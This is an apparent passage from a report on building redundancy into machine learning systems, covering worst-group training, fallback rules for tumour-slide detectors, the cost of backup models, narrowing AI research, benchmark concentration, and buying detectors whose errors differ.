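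Training models on different data may be a safer way to make them differ. Wortsman and colleagues cite work by Mustafa and colleagues, who combined models pretrained on different datasets. Under distribution shift, these ensembles were 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate than ensembles of a similar number of models trained on the same dataset.

### Training for the worst group

The methods so far add models, whereas worst-group training changes what a single model learns. It minimises the error on the worst-performing group instead of the average error, by giving more weight to groups with a high loss. In the earlier example of online comments, a model got 2% of comments about group A wrong and 40% of those about group B. Suppose worst-group training changes these error rates to 6% and 12% (invented numbers, like the originals).

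| Share of comments about group B | Average error, ordinary training | Average error, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 12.5% | 6.75% | 6.75% |
| 50% | 21% | 9% |

Here redundancy does lower the score, since the average error on the original mixture rises by 2.4 points. The trade is worthwhile if the developer expects group B to make up more than an eighth of later comments, or if errors about group B do more harm. The method requires group labels, and the developer has to know beforehand which groups matter. Training error doesn't show whether the method is working, because a large network may fit every training example. Every group then has zero training error and the weights have nothing left to correct, but the network still makes errors on new comments about group B. The developer can therefore measure improvement only on new examples from the worst group.

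Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply a related idea to language models without group labels. They split each of the model's answers into passages at points where the next-word prediction was uncertain, and give more weight to passages with a high loss. In one version the weight grows exponentially with the loss, so at a typical setting a passage with a loss one unit higher might count 2.7 times as much. Training took 16% to 17% longer than with the unweighted version of the same method, and the weighting adds no computation when the model is run.

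An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way gained 4.4 points (22 of 500 problems) on MATH-500, a set of competition problems harder than most of the model's training data. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, a Qwen model rose from 37.8% to 40.5% with the exponential version, but ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions also reached 40.5%, so this result is weak evidence that the weighting itself helped.

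Developers can also choose a prompt for its worst-case performance, which needs no training of the main model. The evidence that this works is poor so far. Li (2025) claims in the abstract of *DRO-InstructZero* that accuracy on rewriting text in a formal style rose from 61.3% to between 85% and 90%, but the results section shows a rise from 63% to 68%. Across 32 tasks the mean rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, and six tasks got worse.

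### A fallback and a rule for handing over

A fallback is a simpler system, or a person, that takes over when the main system can't be trusted. It can be less accurate overall if it does well on the cases it receives. Beechly's sorter used a third method as its fallback when the first two disagreed. For tumour slides, the fallback could be a pathologist, and the simplest rule is to send them every slide on which two detectors disagree.

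The table returns to detectors that err on 10% of slides and share one fate on half of them. It assumes a yes-or-no answer.

| Arrangement | Slides sent to a pathologist | Wrong without warning |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0% | 10% |
| Three detectors, majority vote | 0% | 6.4% |
| Two detectors, hand over if they disagree | 9% | 5.5% |
| Three detectors, hand over unless all agree | 13.5% | 5.05% |

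If the pathologist misjudges 5% of the slides handed over, two detectors with a hand-over rule have a total error of about 6%, slightly lower than a vote of three detectors. This system uses one fewer detector than the vote but requires the pathologist to read nine of every 100 slides. Adding a third detector increases the number of readings by half and catches only about one more error per 200 slides.

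Cooper and colleagues describe a system that declines to answer when retrained models agree too little. Discussing this work, Cohen and colleagues point out that models can agree consistently on the wrong label. If the hospital's two detectors differ only in their random seeds, Abe and colleagues' results suggest that it might do nearly as well by handing over the slides on which a single detector is unsure. The hospital can also base its rule for handing over slides on conditions that staff can observe. After a change of scanner, for example, it can send every slide to a pathologist until it has tested the detectors on the new images.

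The hospital has to keep enough pathologists who still read slides regularly, because they are the fallback. It should also check a random sample of the slides on which the detectors agree, because the system doesn't flag errors there. If the error rate in that sample rises while the hand-over rate stays level, the rule is missing the shift. If the hand-over rate triples, the rule may be working, but the pathologists may not have time for the extra slides.

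### Deciding what to buy

A developer should first try options that cost almost nothing. If a fine-tuned model and its original are both available and the original can already do the task, averaging their weights takes minutes, and testing the result on familiar and shifted data shows whether it helped. Before paying for a backup, the developer should calculate whether the expected benefit justifies the cost.

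Suppose two detectors each have an error rate p, their errors have a correlation r, and a reviewer correctly settles every disagreement. By the formula for joint failure, the second detector prevents p(1 − p)(1 − r) errors per slide and causes twice that many reviews. If an error costs L, a review costs h and running the second detector costs c per slide, the backup pays when

$$p(1-p)(1-r)(L-2h)>c$$

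The left side is zero when the detectors always fail together. It is negative when a review costs more than half as much as an error, and then even a free backup with independent errors isn't worth having.

Both p and r can change when conditions do, so the developer should calculate the saving separately for ordinary and changed conditions, then weight each saving by how likely those conditions are. The developer should do the same calculation for spending the same money on a better single detector. In this invented example, an error costs 1,000, a review costs 20, and the two options cost the same to run.

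| | Ordinary slides | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the present detector | 5% | 20% |
| Correlation with a second detector | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Saving per slide from the second detector | 23 | 15 |
| Error of a better single detector | 3.5% | 15.7% |
| Saving per slide from the better detector | 15 | 43 |

The second detector is a better purchase than the better single detector only if the shift affects fewer than about 22% of slides. If the correlation after the shift were 0.3, the second detector would save about 108 per shifted slide and would be the better purchase however often the shift occurred.

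The choice can therefore depend on r under changed conditions, which a test on familiar slides doesn't measure. A hospital without labelled slides from those conditions can repeat the calculation with r close to 1, and buy the backup if it is still worth its price. If the backup is worth its price only at a low r, the hospital should next spend money on labelling a few hundred slides from the new conditions.

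## Keeping alternatives alive in research and purchasing

A hospital can buy a second detector that errs on different slides from its first only if someone still makes one. That depends on which methods researchers keep studying and which products buyers keep paying for, so the whole field partly determines how much redundancy is available to any one developer or buyer.

### How concentrated research has become

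Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of topics in AI papers. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million articles posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, produced 750 topics, and they dropped 193, mostly for being too generic. One measure of diversity depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics, and another on how far apart the topics are. A third combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them.

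On the two measures that take account of how papers spread, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017, although some versions of the analysis show a slight decline. The data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so research may have changed since.

Papers with at least one author at a company covered a narrower range of topics than equally large samples of other papers, and other researchers cited them about twice as often. The contrast was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations, using 18 versions of a regression that controlled for how many papers each organisation published. The difference between companies and other organisations was larger than chance would usually produce in only five versions, though companies covered a narrower range in all five. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford,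 were also among the organisations with the narrowest range.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied datasets instead of topics. They took 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research, and grouped them into 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If papers use dataset i a total of $x_i$ times and there are n datasets, it is

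$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n\sum_j x_j}$$

Koch and colleagues used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers on each task used the available datasets. They multiplied it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. With five datasets and 100 uses, that could mean 68 uses of one dataset and 8 of each of the others. After controlling for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the same example, a rise of that size to 0.60 would mean the leading dataset's share grew from 59% to 68%. The trend was weaker in language processing.

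Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks. Only about 7% of papers on image generation evaluated their models on data made for that task.

Two later counts are consistent with this, though neither repeats the measurement. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers using a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. *AgentExpt* (2025) covers 108,825 papers and finds that the reuse rate of baselines (the existing methods that researchers compare a new one with) has stayed above 70% in recent years. A high reuse rate is weaker evidence of concentration, because researchers could be reusing thousands of different baselines.

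*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks, 63.2% of which only one developer mentioned. The paper calls this fragmented, because buyers can seldom compare two companies' models on the same test. Yet AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. A few widely used tests and many that developers hardly ever share would also produce a high Gini coefficient, so the finding is compatible with that of Koch and colleagues. The shared tests also resemble each other, and ten of the fifteen most popular include mathematics.

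In narrower areas a single test can dominate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three of them used BBQ, a test of social bias, as either their only bias benchmark or one of two. If BBQ misses some kind of bias, those announcements contain little else that could reveal it.

Developers choose what to announce, and they may run many more tests privately. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. Their figures therefore describe what companies advertise, which may differ from what guides the companies' training.

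### The hardware lottery

Researchers also converge because they use the same chips. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) uses the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had worked out many of the key ideas behind neural networks by the 1980s, for example, but could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when graphics chips designed for video games turned out to suit the calculations. That success attracted money for more chips, data and software of the same kind, which made other approaches relatively more expensive to try.

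Pruning is a smaller example. Von Rad and colleagues found that removing individual weights hardly speeds up a language model on ordinary software. A developer who judges pruning by speed on today's systems will see little use for it, even if a chip that skipped the removed weights would run the pruned model much faster.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the idea to transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect other designs, such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. The paper acknowledges that concentrating on what existing chips do well also speeds up progress. It is hard to measure how often a better idea loses in this way, because ideas that never ran at scale have no scores to compare and the well-known cases are ideas that eventually won.

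Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for planned types of chip before these are widely available, which could help create a market for the chips. The researchers bear the risk that their work will be wasted if the chip never arrives.

### What concentration buys

According to Koch and colleagues, government funders brought benchmarks into machine learning after the 1980s because they wanted to know what their grants were achieving. A shared benchmark spares small groups from collecting and labelling their own data. It also lets researchers agree quickly on which method is ahead, without waiting for peer review. Koch and colleagues say these advantages contributed to the field's unusually fast progress. Researchers need to concentrate on a benchmark to some extent to find out whether it is any good, because only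 heavy use exposes its faults. Much of the resulting progress was real. After ten years of work on the same test, image classifiers mostly kept their ranking when tested on new images.

Variety can also be a sign of waste. Klinger and colleagues point out that some academics may stay with older methods out of inertia, or because they lack the skills or computers for newer ones. Work on a weaker method takes time away from improving the stronger one, and anyone who uses the weaker system in the meantime gets more errors.

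### How a field can drop the better method

Researchers who report honestly and reason correctly can still settle on the worse of two methods. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how this happens. His historical example is peptic ulcers (Zollman 2009). The idea that bacteria cause ulcers dates from the nineteenth century, but most doctors had abandoned it by the time Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. They won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

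In a simple version of the model, scientists choose between an established method A, which they know works half the time, and a new method B, which works either 60% or 40% of the time. Each scientist uses the method they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs based on the results they see. They learn nothing about B from using A. Each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

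Suppose B really is better. Ana thinks this is 30% likely, Ben 55% and Carla 70%, so Ana uses A while Ben and Carla each try B ten times. Each is unlucky and gets four successes and six failures. The table shows the probability each person then gives to B being better.

| | At the start | If all three share results | If Ben and Carla share only with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 8% | 8% |
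| Ben | 55% | 19% | 35% |
| Carla | 70% | 32% | 51% |

If all three share their results, nobody tries B again, so they never learn that it is the better method. With these starting beliefs, the first round ends this way about 6% of the time. If Ben and Carla share only with Ana, Carla still slightly favours B and keeps trying it. If she then has six successes in every ten tries, which is average for B, Ana switches to B after seeing four more rounds of her results. Ben returns to B after seeing the results of Ana's first round with it.

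Limiting what scientists share slows them down. If B had been the worse method, Carla would have taken longer to give it up. Zollman (2007) found a robust trade-off between how reliably and how quickly a community reaches the right answer. A public leaderboard is close to full sharing, because everyone sees every score at once.

The blog post *What is the Zollman effect?* cites a later conclusion by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor that the effect occurs only with hard problems, where it is difficult to tell which method is better. The example is consistent with this. If Ben and Carla each made 100 tries instead of ten, the chance that the first round would put everybody off B would fall from 6% to about 0.1%. Scientists who learn from each other still usually settle on the better method, and they do better than scientists working alone, according to March 2025 lecture slides on this kind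 of model hosted by the Indian research centre ICTS.

Finding out which of two models scores higher today is an easy problem in this sense, because a test can have thousands of questions. It is much harder to tell whether a method that trails today would lead with ten times the data or on a different chip, so a field is more likely to give up on such a method too early. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that measures to preserve diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. This risk is a reason to support alternatives temporarily, with a set date for reconsidering, rather than restrict what researchers publish.

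### Models that learn from models

The best amount of diversity can also depend on how far ahead one looks. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied what happens when language models train on text that language models wrote. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round. They ran ten rounds and measured after each one how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text.

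A single model did best at first, because it learned from all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Measured by average performance up to a given round, it led for at most three rounds with one family of models and two with the other. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models had the best average. A group of sixteen began badly but improved over time, and when Hodel and West extended the experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models rose further. The single model's decline was worse when larger models were used. Mixing in 10% genuine text in each round slowed the decline, but the number of models had a stronger effect.

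Even the larger models had only 350 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. Because the data is divided, each of the 16 copies also makes only about a sixteenth as many updates per round as the single model, so each copy may be more stable partly because it moved less from its starting point. Training one model alone on a sixteenth of the data would help test this. The experiment supports keeping several models if training on model output continues for many rounds, but policymakers can't use it to decide how many companies or models the field needs.

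### Funding methods that trail

A public funder could reserve money for methods that score poorly today. Taxpayers would fund this, and progress on the leading methods would be slower. Klinger and colleagues doubt that this would be easy, because governments prefer technologies that promise early economic results and public research budgets are small beside those of the large technology companies. Applicants also know more than the funder about how unusual their work is, so they can present ordinary research as a neglected alternative. The funder could limit this by requiring applicants to name in advance a condition, such as very little training data, under which their method should beat the leading one, and by testing the method under that condition before renewing the grant.

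The evidence that such funding is worthwhile is mostly historical. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, had few practical uses for decades before it became essential. But that example is well known because it succeeded. Klinger and colleagues say they lack the evidence to recommend particular measures with confidence.

As a rough calculation, suppose that keeping a method alive costs 5 million a year for ten years, and that there is a 2% chance the field will need it. The spending is worthwhile only if having the method ready would then be worth more than 2.5 billion. If a few researchers with working code could keep it alive for half a million a year, the threshold would fall to 250 million. Funders would therefore benefit from knowing the level of activity below which a research topic dies out, which Klinger and colleagues suggest measuring.

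### Private tests that change

Developers find it harder to fit a model to a test if the questions are secret and change regularly. The organiser pays for the new questions and, as Baack and colleagues note, for rerunning older models so that scores remain comparable. An organiser who changes the questions four times a year and reruns 20 older models each time pays for 80 extra evaluations a year. Rerunning only five models that span the range of scores would reduce this to 20 and would still show whether the new questions were harder.

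Developers can raise their benchmark scores by training models on retired questions, or by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, as some did on Chatbot Arena. A company that runs its model on its own servers could also record the test questions as they arrive.

The rebuilt arithmetic test GSM1k is good evidence that fresh questions expose memorised answers, but not that they keep more methods in use. If the new questions are of the same kind and are scored the same way, the test will favour the same methods. To give alternatives a chance, an organiser would also have to vary the conditions, for example by limiting training data in one edition and computing power in another.

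### Scores for each part of a benchmark

An average can conceal where a model fails, and reporting the parts separately gives a trailing method a chance to show where it leads. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing a second number, which they call HARMONY, beside the average. They divide a benchmark's questions into k groups, or subdomains, by how similarly the model responds to them. If group i contains a share $w_i$ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$ and its overall accuracy is μ, then

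$$p_i\propto w_i\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right),\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The $p_i$ add up to 1, and b reflects the typical spread of the group accuracies but is never less than 2 points. H is 1 if the groups are equally large and the model does equally well on all of them. H approaches 0 if only one group, or a small part of the benchmark, is close to the average.

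Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied this to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, then removed near-duplicate questions from groups that were too large. Average scores changed little on benchmarks that already had a high H, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but changed substantially on PubMedQA, which tests medical knowledge. A buyer who relied on the original PubMedQA average would have judged a model largely on the benchmark's most common kind of question.

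H is not a substitute for the worst score, as three invented models on a biology test with equally large groups show.

| Microbes | Animals | Plants | Average | Lowest | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 83% | 82% | 75% | 80% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 0.98 |

The third model gets two in five plant questions wrong but still scores almost as high as the first because b grows with the typical spread. When most groups differ, even large differences between them have little effect on the score. Someone who needs to classify plants should look at the lowest group score.

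Reporting scores by group takes almost no extra computing because the model has already answered the questions, but measuring each group's score precisely requires more questions. If a test has ten groups of 100 questions and a model is truly 80% accurate on all of them, its lowest measured group score will still be about 74% on average. The organiser should fix the groups beforehand, because a developer who chose them after seeing the results could merge a weak group with a strong one. Even then, some failures will not show up. For example, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell on X-rays that had no obvious feature in common.

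### Buying for joint failure

A buyer who wants a backup can make shared errors a criterion in the tender. The buyer runs each bidder's system and the system already in use on the same labelled cases, then counts the cases that both get wrong. The buyer pays for the labels and may have to accept a higher price or a slightly higher error rate than the best single product has. Knight and Leveson's study of programs and Kim and colleagues' comparison of language models are good evidence that separate suppliers can share mistakes, but neither study tested a purchasing rule.

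The buyer has to count joint failures as a share of all cases. Suppose the current detector and a bidder's detector each make 50 errors on 1,000 slides, 26 of them on the same slides. If the buyer instead measured the share of the bidder's errors that overlap, the bidder could cut it from 52% to about 27% by giving wrong answers on 50 more slides chosen at random, without reducing the number of joint failures. Two suppliers may also resell the same underlying model, so the contract should require them to name it and report any change.

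Hospitals that each follow this rule separately may all end up with the same pair of detectors. A large buyer such as a national health service could prevent that by reserving some of its orders for a second supplier. Suppose it checks a million slides a year, four-fifths of them with a leading detector that has a 5% error rate and the rest with a second detector that has a 6% error rate. Using the second detector causes 2,000 extra errors a year. If a new stain raises the leading detector's error rate to 15% but leaves the other at 6%, the service can switch all its slides to the second detector within, say, a month. Without a second supplier, it might need a year to find a replacement, and would make about 84,000 more errors over that year.

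With these invented numbers, the reserved orders prevent more errors than they cause if the chance of such a change in any year is above 2.4%. If the same change would break both detectors half the time, the threshold doubles to 4.8%. The service should therefore test both detectors on slides with unfamiliar stains before it reserves any orders.
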